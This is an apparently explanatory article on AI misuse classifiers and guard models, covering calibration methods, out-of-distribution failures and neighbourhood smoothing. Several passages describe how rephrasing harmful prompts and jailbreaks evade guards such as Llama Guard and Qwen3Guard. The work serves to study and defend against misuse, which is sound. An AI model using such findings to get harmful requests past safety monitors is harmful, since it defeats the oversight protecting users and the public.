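# Confidence smoothing and out-of-distribution detection in AI misuse classifiers

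## How misuse classifiers score requests and why unfamiliar misuse defeats them

A misuse classifier scores how likely a request to an AI model, or the model's answer, is to involve harmful use. Companies that offer language models run these classifiers alongside them and block or review whatever scores too high. The classifiers learn from labelled examples and do well on requests that resemble them. They often fail on novel misuse, meaning harmful use whose wording, subject or setting is absent from the training examples, and may even score it as almost certainly harmless.

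Two kinds of method address the problem. Confidence smoothing adjusts an input's score using the scores or labels of nearby inputs, which may be similar requests, rewrites of the same request, or neighbouring tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Out-of-distribution detection measures how much an input differs from the training data and flags it when the difference is large. Much of the theory behind both comes from image recognition and other areas of machine learning, and does not always apply to misuse.

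### From text to action

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that impersonates a bank and requests the recipient's password. Software first splits the request into tokens. A language model then turns the tokens into activations, which are lists of numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. Many classifiers instead use an embedding, a single list of numbers that represents the whole text. Similar texts have embeddings that are close together.

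The last stage of a simple classifier reduces the list *h* to a single number, the logit. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant: z = w·h + b. Training sets the weights and the constant. A logit can take any value, so the classifier uses the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to convert it to a harm probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −3 becomes 0.05.

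The system flags or blocks an input when its probability score exceeds a chosen threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a fast prompt filter, uses a sigmoid to compute this score from the prompt's embedding. With a higher threshold, such as 0.50, it produces fewer false alarms but may let some harmful prompts through.

Confidence is the probability that the classifier assigns to its own predicted label, whereas the harm probability is always the probability of the "harmful" label. If the fake bank message gets a harm probability of 0.03, the predicted label is "harmless" and the confidence is 0.97. Some systems act on both numbers. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. Otherwise, it computes an uncertainty score, 1 minus the highest probability it gives to any label, and sends the prompt to review when that score reaches 0.45.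 All other prompts go through. A review step like this catches cases where the classifier is uncertain, but it misses confident mistakes. The fake bank message, at 0.97 confidence, has an uncertainty of only 0.03 and would go through.

Classifiers that score an answer as the model writes it produce a series of probabilities, so they also need a rule for when that series should trigger a flag. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes a probability at every token of the answer. A single threshold would flag isolated spikes, while requiring a long run of high scores would miss a harmful answer of two or three tokens. The system therefore flags an answer after one very high score or two high scores in a row, and the flag then stays on.

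### Guard models, probes and stored examples

The designs differ mainly in where the internal representation comes from. A guard model is a language model separate from the one it protects. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, so the probability the model gives its first token serves as the score.

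A probe is much smaller and reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) fed the 4,096 activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of a prompt to a six-layer network about 0.16% of the model's size. The probe ran in under a millisecond. On AEGIS 2.0, a public set of labelled conversations, it caught 81% of the harmful prompts. Its F1, which combines the share of harm caught with the share of flags that are right, was 83.5, against a published 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. However, the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so the result applies to familiar kinds of harm.

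A guard can also compare each request with stored examples instead of using a trained classifier. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) proposed such a guard in *kNNGuard*. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) explains that the guard keeps 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples per task and finds the 13 closest to the new request. It then scores the request by a vote over the labels of these nearest neighbours.

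Large services combine designs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a guard model, and the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two logits (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the guard model). In a month's trial on production traffic from December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The first threshold can be low because crossing it only triggers a second check.

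### Counting the errors

Recall is the share of harmful requests a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. The invented counts below are for one classifier at two thresholds, on 100 harmful and 900 harmless requests.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged (of 100) | 80 | 92 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 8 |
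| Harmless requests flagged (of 900) | 27 | 90 |
| Recall | 80% | 92% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches twelve more harmful requests but adds 63 false alarms. In real traffic, there would be more false alarms for each catch, because harmful requests are far rarer than one in ten. At a false positive rate of 3%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would block 30,000 of them. This is why Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers at thresholds that refuse only 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges.

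AUROC summarises performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC can overstate how well a classifier detects novel misuse. If every score drops by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but harmful requests can fall below a threshold that the operator set on older data.

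Each of these figures was measured on a particular set of test inputs. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data on which developers fitted the classifier, and out-of-distribution otherwise. It can differ from that data in length as well as subject. Ronchetti gave kNNGuard stored examples of up to 256 tokens, then tested it on harmful and harmless prompts of various lengths. With activations from Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the AUROC was 0.706 on short prompts and 0.521, close to chance, on prompts above 1,000 tokens.

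### Why a classifier can be sure where it has no data

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is summed only over the training examples, so an absurd score on a kind of text absent from them adds nothing to it. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every training example and give opposite verdicts on an unfamiliar request, and the training data provide no basis for choosing between them. The examples determine the boundary between "harmful" and "harmless" only where they lie near it. Elsewhere, the boundary's position depends on how the fitted weights happen to extrapolate.

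Even a category the developers anticipated can have few examples. Inan and colleagues collected 13,997 prompts for the first Llama Guard. Of these, 3,915 were about criminal planning, but only 166 were about guns and illegal weapons and 89 about suicide and self-harm. More than half of the prompts (7,228) were safe. The team held back a quarter of the full set for evaluation.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of neural network becomes more confident far from its training data, instead of giving probabilities closer to 0.5. A ReLU network is built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. It divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are a linear function of the input. If an input moves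 outwards along a straight line from the origin, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The logits then change in proportion to the distance, the gap between the largest logit and the others keeps growing, and the confidence approaches 1. In the simplest case, with a logit of 2 and no constant term, tripling the distance raises the logit to 6 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.998, even though the input is no better evidence of harm than before.

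The theorem holds for almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights. Hein and colleagues also point out that dividing the logits by a constant, a standard remedy for overconfidence, does not help detect such inputs. In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that fade with distance from the training points, and they show that its confidence far from the data falls back to an even split between the classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a class whose probability overtakes that of the original classes as the input moves away from the data. An ordinary two-label classifier has no such class, and its two probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of "harmful" raises the probability of "harmless" by the same amount.

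The theorem doesn't prove anything about misuse classifiers, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply even to images, which they used in their experiments. A guard model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and modern language models rescale their activations at every layer, so inputs cannot grow in the way the proof requires. Only the weaker point about training carries over, that nothing in the loss pushes confidence down where there are no examples.

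### The same request in a different form

Changing only the surface form of a harmful request can get it past a guard model. In a small preliminary experiment for *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave LlamaGuard-8B 100 unsafe prompts in plain language from the Aegis dataset, and it caught 72%. They then produced three versions of each prompt, each with a different change to its surface form but the same harmful intent. Of the resulting 300 prompts, LlamaGuard-8B caught 50% of those with the first change, 20% with the second and 12% with the third.

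With 100 prompts in each group, chance could move any of these figures by up to about ten percentage points, far too little to explain a fall from 72% to 12%. The results include detection rates but no confidences, so a prompt that narrowly missed the threshold counts the same as one that the classifier scored as almost certainly safe. The test also contained no harmless prompts in altered form, so it gives no false positive rate. The percentages are no guide to what a current guard would catch, because the classifier is old. Yang and colleagues name LlamaGuard-3-8B as the baseline in their later experiments, and Meta has since released Llama Guard 4.

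Other guard models share this weakness to very different degrees. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the accuracy of ten of them on prompts from public datasets and on 145 prompts written for the study. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Young suspects that some models saw the public prompts in training, which would inflate their accuracy on them. Also, 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, so accuracy on them is nearly the same as recall, whereas accuracy on the public prompts also counts harmless requests correctly allowed. The size of the gap is uncertain for these reasons and because the new set is small.

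### Two questions about one score

A harm probability of 0.03 on an unfamiliar request raises two questions. The first is how confident the classifier should be, given similar cases. Confidence smoothing addresses this but requires similar cases. The second is whether the classifier has seen anything like the request before, which an out-of-distribution detector tries to measure.

A familiar request can still be hard to classify. A question about household chemicals may resemble hundreds of labelled examples, but if half of them are harmful, the right score is still close to 0.5. A request can also be unfamiliar and harmless, as a request for a soup recipe in Welsh may be to a classifier trained on English. Unfamiliarity alone is no evidence of harm, and a detector that treated it as evidence would penalise harmless requests because they were written in Welsh.

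In kNNGuard, each of the 13 nearest neighbours votes with a weight of 1 divided by its distance, and the guard divides the result by the sum of the weights. Doubling all the distances therefore leaves the score unchanged. If all 13 neighbours are allowed examples, the harm score is 0 whether they are near-copies of the request or just the closest of many distant examples. The distances themselves indicate how close the examples are. Ronchetti measured them on a task unrelated to misuse, checking whether an answer agrees with a source passage, using activations from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. As the inputs became longer than the short stored examples, the average distance to the neighbours rose from 0.706 to 0.869 and the AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.598.

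## How far a classifier's stated confidence can be trusted

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be correct on 90% of the requests it labels with 90% confidence. In symbols, P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p for every p, where ŷ is the predicted label, y is the correct label and p̂ is the confidence. Calibration matters when a system acts on how high the confidence is, for instance by sending low-confidence requests to review.

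No test set is large enough to check every value of p. Researchers therefore sort the predictions into groups by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of its predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in group m, N is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the group's predictions that are correct, and conf is the group's average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 80 right. The gap is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. If the test also includes 300 predictions at 70% confidence and 210 are right, that group has no gap. The ECE is then (100/400) × 0.15 = 0.0375.

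Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a group of predictions. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to 100 prompts in English and gets them all right, then gives 90% confidence to 100 prompts in an unfamiliar language and gets 80 right. Accuracy over the whole group is 90%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, although the classifier is underconfident in English and overconfident in the other language. An average can hide errors on a small amount of novel misuse in the same way. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) cites earlier work showing that grouping tends to make ECE understate the true error.

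A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. If 10% of requests are harmful, a classifier that labels every request harmless with 90% confidence has an ECE of 0 but catches nothing. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, relies mainly on other measures. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the harm probability and the true label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The useless classifier scores 0.09, and a perfect score is 0.

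### Scaling and shifting the logit

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) converts the logits of a guard model's two possible answers, "safe" and "unsafe", into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, the probability of "unsafe" is the sigmoid of the difference z = z_unsafe − z_safe. The paper then tests three corrections, each a simple change to z.

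Temperature scaling divides the logit by a positive number T, the temperature. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a held-out set of labelled examples. With T = 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, which lowers the harm probability from 0.98 to 0.88, and a logit of −4 becomes −2, which raises it from 0.02 to 0.12.

Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. It also keeps their signs, so every input stays on the same side of 0.5. Decisions at other thresholds can change. For example, dividing a logit of 3 by 2 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.82, so the input would no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would flag exactly the same inputs as before.

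Scaling can still affect which requests go to review, but only imprecisely. The fake bank message from the previous section had a harm probability of 0.03, or a logit of about −3.5. If a system reviews everything below 60% confidence, T would have to be about 8.6 for the message to reach a reviewer. At that temperature, every request whose original harm probability was between 0.03 and 0.97 would also go to review.

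In contextual calibration, developers give the guard model an input with no content, such as a single space. They divide its later probabilities by the ones it gives that input and rescale the results to add up to 1, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the logit. The original Llama Guard gave a space a 75.5% chance of being safe. A request with a harm probability of 0.40 therefore ends up with (0.40/0.245) / (0.40/0.245 + 0.60/0.755) = 0.67, and its label changes from "safe" to "unsafe". The method assumes that an empty prompt should get an even split, which is debatable because an empty prompt is harmless.

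Batch calibration also adds a constant, but estimates it from a batch of unlabelled inputs. It divides each probability by the average for that label over the batch, so it treats any imbalance in the batch as bias in the model. If most of the inputs really are harmful and the average harm probability is 0.9, a request that scored 0.9 drops to 0.5. Neither method changes the order of the inputs, but both can move inputs across 0.5, which can change recall and the false positive rate.

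### Guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Six of the models could classify prompts, and the table gives their average ECE over seven sets of prompts, before and after each correction.

| Guard model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 |
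| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 0.220 | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.287 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.213 |

Even the lowest average calibration error before correction, 0.144, is large. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. The Llama Guard models' mistakes were more often misses than false alarms. On WildGuardMix, the original Llama Guard flagged 2.4% of the harmless prompts but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones.

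Contextual calibration helped five of the six models a little and made WildGuard much worse. WildGuard gave an input of a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction changed the label to "unsafe" for any request with a harm probability above 0.005. WildGuard's ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.001 on HarmBench, which contains only requests for harmful content, but rose from 0.338 to 0.587 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where about two thirds of the prompts are safe. Batch calibration erred in the opposite direction on HarmBench, correcting for the lack of safe prompts as if it were bias and raising WildGuard's ECE to 0.306.

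Temperature scaling worked better when the guards classified answers instead of prompts, lowering the average expected calibration error (ECE) for eight of the nine models. The exception was MD-Judge, whose ECE was the lowest to begin with and rose from 0.114 to 0.145.

These models are now old, but newer measurements cover Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

### Scoring the whole text instead of one word

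A guard that learns to predict one word can rely on a few telling phrases. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed test prompts to several guards a tenth at a time and recomputed the harm probability at each step. In conventional guards, the probability often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a suspicious fragment such as "credit card details" appeared, whatever the rest of the prompt contained.

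Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, scores the text differently. It builds on a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. The guard hides about 15% of the tokens and measures how well it can restore them, once with the label "unsafe" attached to the text and once with the label "safe". The score is the difference between the two results:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

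The guard estimates each term from three random choices of hidden tokens. A positive score s means that the text is more likely under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". The sigmoid of s is the harm probability, assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

Lek and colleagues compared 13 guards on seven datasets they had kept out of LLaDA-Guard's training. The table shows five of the guards, and its last column gives the average cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

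| Guard model | Average ECE | Average cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.0875 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0951 | 0.474 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.1091 | 0.479 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.1274 | 1.687 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.1384 | 0.483 |

ECE can miss large differences between classifiers. Llama Guard 4's ECE is slightly better than Qwen3Guard's, but its cross-entropy is more than three times as high. A mistake that gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the cross-entropy before averaging, and one that gives it 0.001 adds 6.9, but the two affect ECE almost equally.

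Confident mistakes matter most when a guard blocks requests automatically, so Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all test examples that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. They report a low rate for LLaDA-Guard and a substantially higher one for Qwen3Guard. For the strongest conventional guards as a group, which includes WildGuard, they report only that these did worse on this rate or on ECE.

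LLaDA-Guard's lead in average ECE is less secure than it appears. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, XSTest-Response. About half of its advantage over WildGuard comes from PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about killing mosquitoes. Without PHTest, the average is 0.077 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.088 for WildGuard. It is also not clear that the scoring method produced the lead. The same model classified less well when it predicted the label directly, but Lek and colleagues give no ECE for that version. The datasets also cover well-known harms such as violence and hate speech, so good calibration on them does not imply good calibration on novel misuse.

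### Better calibration, the same false alarms

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the text a model receives so that the model disregards its original instructions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained detectors for such attacks and tested them on 1,472 hard benign prompts, which were harmless texts that used much of the vocabulary of an attack but contained no attempt to override instructions. Their subjects included computer security and the design of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

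Two of the detectors, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, were fine-tuned language models. Both were overconfident, and their best temperatures were about 2.0 and 1.8. Temperature scaling cut DeBERTa's ECE from 0.0114 to 0.0052 and DistilBERT's from 0.0114 to 0.0049. The false positive rate on the hard benign prompts stayed at 38.3% for DeBERTa and 47.0% for DistilBERT, because temperature scaling cannot move a score across the 0.5 threshold.

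In one training run, DeBERTa was highly confident in most of its false alarms. It gave 32.1% of the hard benign prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9, and 62.8% a probability of at most 0.1. Only about 66% of these confident predictions were right, which leaves a gap of at least 0.24 between confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011 must therefore come from data much closer to the training set.

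Because scaling preserves order, moving the threshold can achieve everything that scaling can. Shire and Kim searched the full range of thresholds for one that kept F1 on ordinary test data at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the 872 hard benign prompts taken from public collections. No threshold met both conditions for any detector they trained. The lowest average false positive rate they reached was 22.6%.

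Each detector was trained five times, with only the random seed changed. The five DeBERTa versions had nearly identical F1, but the threshold that gave the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A score of 0.5 from one version therefore may not mean the same as 0.5 from another, even when both were trained on the same data and have nearly the same F1.

More training data helped only on prompts that resembled it. Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign examples they had written to the training data. DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts written in a similar style, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections.

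### When the correction meets unfamiliar requests

Temperature scaling works well when the labelled examples resemble later inputs. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tests general-purpose language models as content moderators, using one random half of the data to fit the temperature and the other half to measure the result. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.125 to 0.038 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral-7B.

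The gain from temperature scaling shrinks on data unlike those used to fit the temperature. Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which the safe ones resemble the unsafe ones, and then applied it to every dataset. On XSTest itself, the original Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094, but this result is optimistic because the temperature was fitted on the same prompts. On HarmBench, ECE fell only from 0.681 to 0.667, and on OpenAI's moderation dataset it rose from 0.090 to 0.120. On WildGuardMix, the XSTest temperature reduced ECE from 0.286 to 0.260, while a temperature fitted on just 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data reduced it to 0.199.

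Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safety measures, are a harder test. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 0.088 on HarmBench's plain harmful prompts, but 0.462 on a related set that included jailbreaks. Scaling reduced its ECE on the jailbreak set only to 0.445, and WildGuard's from 0.349 to 0.343. The three Llama Guard models had their lowest ECE on the longest jailbreak prompts, so prompt length does not explain the problem.

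A temperature is a single number that reflects the average overconfidence on the examples used to fit it. Suppose that "safe" is the right answer for 88% of familiar requests with a logit of −4. A temperature of 2 correctly lowers the confidence on these requests from 0.98 to 0.88. If a new kind of jailbreak also produces logits of −4, but "safe" is the right answer only 40% of the time, the corrected confidence is still 0.88, because the correction uses only the logit. Averaging over similar examples, by contrast, can change two equal scores by different amounts.

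Temperature scaling is also limited because a classifier with two labels always predicts the more probable one, so its confidence cannot fall below 0.5 at any temperature. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues described earlier, LlamaGuard-8B caught only 12% of the harmful prompts after the third change to their form. Even at an infinite temperature, its average confidence on those prompts would be 0.5 and its ECE at least 0.38.

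Using a separate model to estimate a guard's reliability does not solve the calibration problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses 13 held-out datasets to evaluate models that estimate whether a guard's decision is correct. The best combination, Microsoft's Phi-4 with IBM's Granite guard, still had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206.

Similar failures occur in other fields. In work on satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a temperature fitted on clear pictures barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that scaling removed only part of the overconfidence of Mistral-7B, used as an ordinary language model, on out-of-distribution data. A fitted correction can even do harm. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*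 (2026), one variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the raw token probabilities when transferred from one kind of maths problem to another.

Labels can also skew a fitted temperature, even on familiar data. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Dogah fitted temperatures on the majority vote of human annotators and on the full spread of their votes. Those fitted on the full spread were roughly 2 to 3.5 times as high. None of the work described here repeats this comparison on guard models, but people disagree about harm as well. The Aegis dataset, for instance, has a "Needs Caution" category for uncertain cases.

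One possible remedy is to fit the correction with more weight on the labelled examples that most resemble the new traffic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* sets out two conditions for this to work. The probability that a given input deserves each label must be the same in the old and new data, and the old data must include every kind of input that occurs in the new. Novel misuse breaks the second condition because the old data contain no examples of it to weight.

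## When averaging confidence over similar examples helps

Averaging the scores of similar requests can correct errors that temperature scaling cannot, but it can also add new ones. Suppose a classifier labels a request harmless with 95% confidence and a nearly identical request harmless with 65%. At least one score is probably wrong, and their average may be closer to the truth than either. But if the two requests only look alike and one is much more likely to be harmful, averaging makes the scores less accurate.

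### Similar inputs, similar labels

The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, in which developers have a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Manifold Regularization* (Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani, 2006) begins with one positive and one negative example. From these alone, the natural boundary is a straight line between them. Unlabelled points can reveal the shape of the data, which in the paper's illustration makes a circular boundary more natural.

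To use unlabelled points in this way, Belkin and colleagues assume that inputs close together along the shape of the data have similar probabilities of each label. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the shape, as on neighbouring turns of a spiral. The shape is called a manifold, which gives the method its name.

The method chooses the function f that minimises this sum:

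(1/l) Σᵢ V(xᵢ, yᵢ, f) + γ_A ‖f‖² + (γ_I / (u + l)²) Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

The first term is the average loss V on the l labelled examples. The second penalises complicated functions. The third covers all the examples, including the u unlabelled ones, and adds a penalty when two connected examples get different scores. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, and the two γ values set how much each penalty counts. With a connection of strength 1, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 add 0.64 to the last sum, while scores of 0.6 and 0.5 add only 0.01.

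*Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning* (Niyogi, 2013) describes a class of problems in which this makes a large difference. No method that uses only labelled examples can learn them effectively, but a method that is given the manifold, or infers it from unlabelled data, needs relatively few labels. The benefit depends on a link between the shape of the data and the labels. Belkin and colleagues note that without such a link, knowing where the inputs lie is unlikely to help much. They keep the second term partly because their assumption may not hold.

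### Training neighbours to agree

Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, use the same idea to improve calibration. Their method, NeSCal, trains a classifier with this loss:

L = L_CE + λ Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ JS(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy, which depends on the labels. The list pᵢ contains the classifier's probability for each label on example i. Wᵢⱼ is 1 if example j is one of the ten nearest neighbours of example i, and 0 otherwise. NeSCal finds the neighbours by comparing the angles between embeddings from the layer before the output. λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, Horowitz and Gal average the penalty over all pairs of neighbours instead of summing it.

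JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. To compute it, take the average of the two lists, m = (pᵢ + pⱼ)/2, and measure how far each list is from m:

JS(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) = ½ KL(pᵢ ‖ m) + ½ KL(pⱼ ‖ m), where KL(u ‖ v) = Σₖ uₖ log₂(uₖ/vₖ)

The divergence is 0 when the lists are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. For two requests labelled harmless with 95% and 65% confidence, the average is 80% and the divergence is 0.11. If the classifier is 99% sure that one request is harmless and 99% sure that the other is harmful, the divergence is 0.92.

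Early in training, the embeddings don't yet group similar examples together, so NeSCal starts with cross-entropy alone. At a chosen point it computes embeddings for the whole training set, finds each example's neighbours and keeps these connections fixed. It then adds the penalty and gradually reduces λ to zero over the rest of training. Horowitz and Gal choose the starting point and the initial λ by trying several values on validation data.

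Unlike kNNGuard, the finished classifier looks up no neighbours when it scores a new request.

The penalty is zero for a classifier that gives every input the same probabilities, even if they are wrong. Only the cross-entropy term favours correct probabilities, so the method depends on good labels.

### How far good calibration spreads

Let a be the true chance that the predicted label is correct for a given input, and c the classifier's confidence. This chance can lie strictly between 0 and 1 because users with different purposes may write identical text, or because annotators disagree. The calibration error for that input is |a − c|, which cannot be observed directly from one labelled example.

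Horowitz and Gal prove a limit on how much this error can grow from one neighbour to the next:

|aⱼ − cⱼ| ≤ |aᵢ − cᵢ| + √(2 ln 2 × JS(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ)) + |aᵢ − aⱼ|

The error for example j is at most the error for its neighbour i, plus an allowance for the difference between their predictions, plus the difference between their true chances of being correct. If i has an error of 0.02, the divergence between the predictions is 0.001 (which gives an allowance of 0.037) and the true chances differ by 0.02, the error for j is at most 0.02 + 0.037 + 0.02 = 0.077. The bound also extends to longer chains of neighbours, but it becomes looser with each step.

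NeSCal reduces only the middle term. It cannot change the true probabilities of the labels, and forcing two predictions together when those probabilities differ has a cost. The same reasoning gives a minimum for the combined error:

|aᵢ − cᵢ| + |aⱼ − cⱼ| ≥ |aᵢ − aⱼ| − √(2 ln 2 × JS(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ))

If the true chances are 0.9 and 0.5 and the predictions are identical, the two errors must add up to at least 0.4.

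These bounds identify which factors matter but predict the actual error poorly. When Horowitz and Gal checked them on two sets of photographs, the bounds held for every pair of neighbours, but the typical difference in confidence was only about 2–4% of the maximum allowed on the first set and 10–13% on the second. The bounds also apply only to training examples, so experiments are needed to tell whether calibration improves on new inputs.

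### Three pairs of neighbours

A second result gives the exact condition under which averaging helps. Suppose that two neighbours receive the same predicted label, and let e = c − a be the signed error of each confidence. Replacing both confidences with their average changes the sum of the squared errors by

½ (aᵢ − aⱼ)² − ½ (eᵢ − eⱼ)²

Averaging therefore reduces the error only if the squared gap between the true chances is smaller than the squared difference between the errors. The theorem uses the expected value of that squared difference over many training runs, since the confidences also depend on random starting weights and data order, which the table leaves out.

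| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chances of being correct | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
| Confidences before averaging | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
| Confidence after averaging | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Squared gap between true chances | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Squared difference between errors | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared errors, before | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
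| Sum of squared errors, after | 0 | 0.045 | 0.08 |

In pair A, one confidence is too high and the other is too low by the same amount, so averaging removes the error. In pair B, both are too high by 0.15, and averaging changes nothing. Pair C was perfectly calibrated before averaging, which makes the classifier underconfident on one request and overconfident on the other.

In most real pairs, the confidences differ partly because the true chances differ and partly because of error. Suppose two requests have true chances of 0.85 and 0.75 and confidences of 0.95 and 0.60. Averaging gives both a confidence of 0.775, which is slightly too low for the first and slightly too high for the second, but it reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.033 to 0.006.

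Temperature scaling is the right correction for pair B. With two labels, a temperature of about 2.1 lowers both confidences from 0.95 to 0.80. The same temperature would correct the first confidence in pair A but lower the second from 0.65 to 0.57, further below the true 0.8. The two methods can therefore complement each other, since smoothing reduces the differences between neighbours' errors and temperature scaling reduces the overconfidence they share.

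Neighbours scored by one network probably tend to err in the same direction, so averaging removes less of the error. If both errors have the same mean, a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ, averaging helps only when |aᵢ − aⱼ| < σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where aᵢ and aⱼ are the neighbours' true chances. For σ = 0.1, these chances must differ by less than 14 percentage points if the errors are independent, but by less than 4.5 if their correlation is 0.9. Horowitz and Gal estimated this limit for ordinary networks at 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in 10 classes, and 10 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

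### A harmless and a harmful request on the same subject

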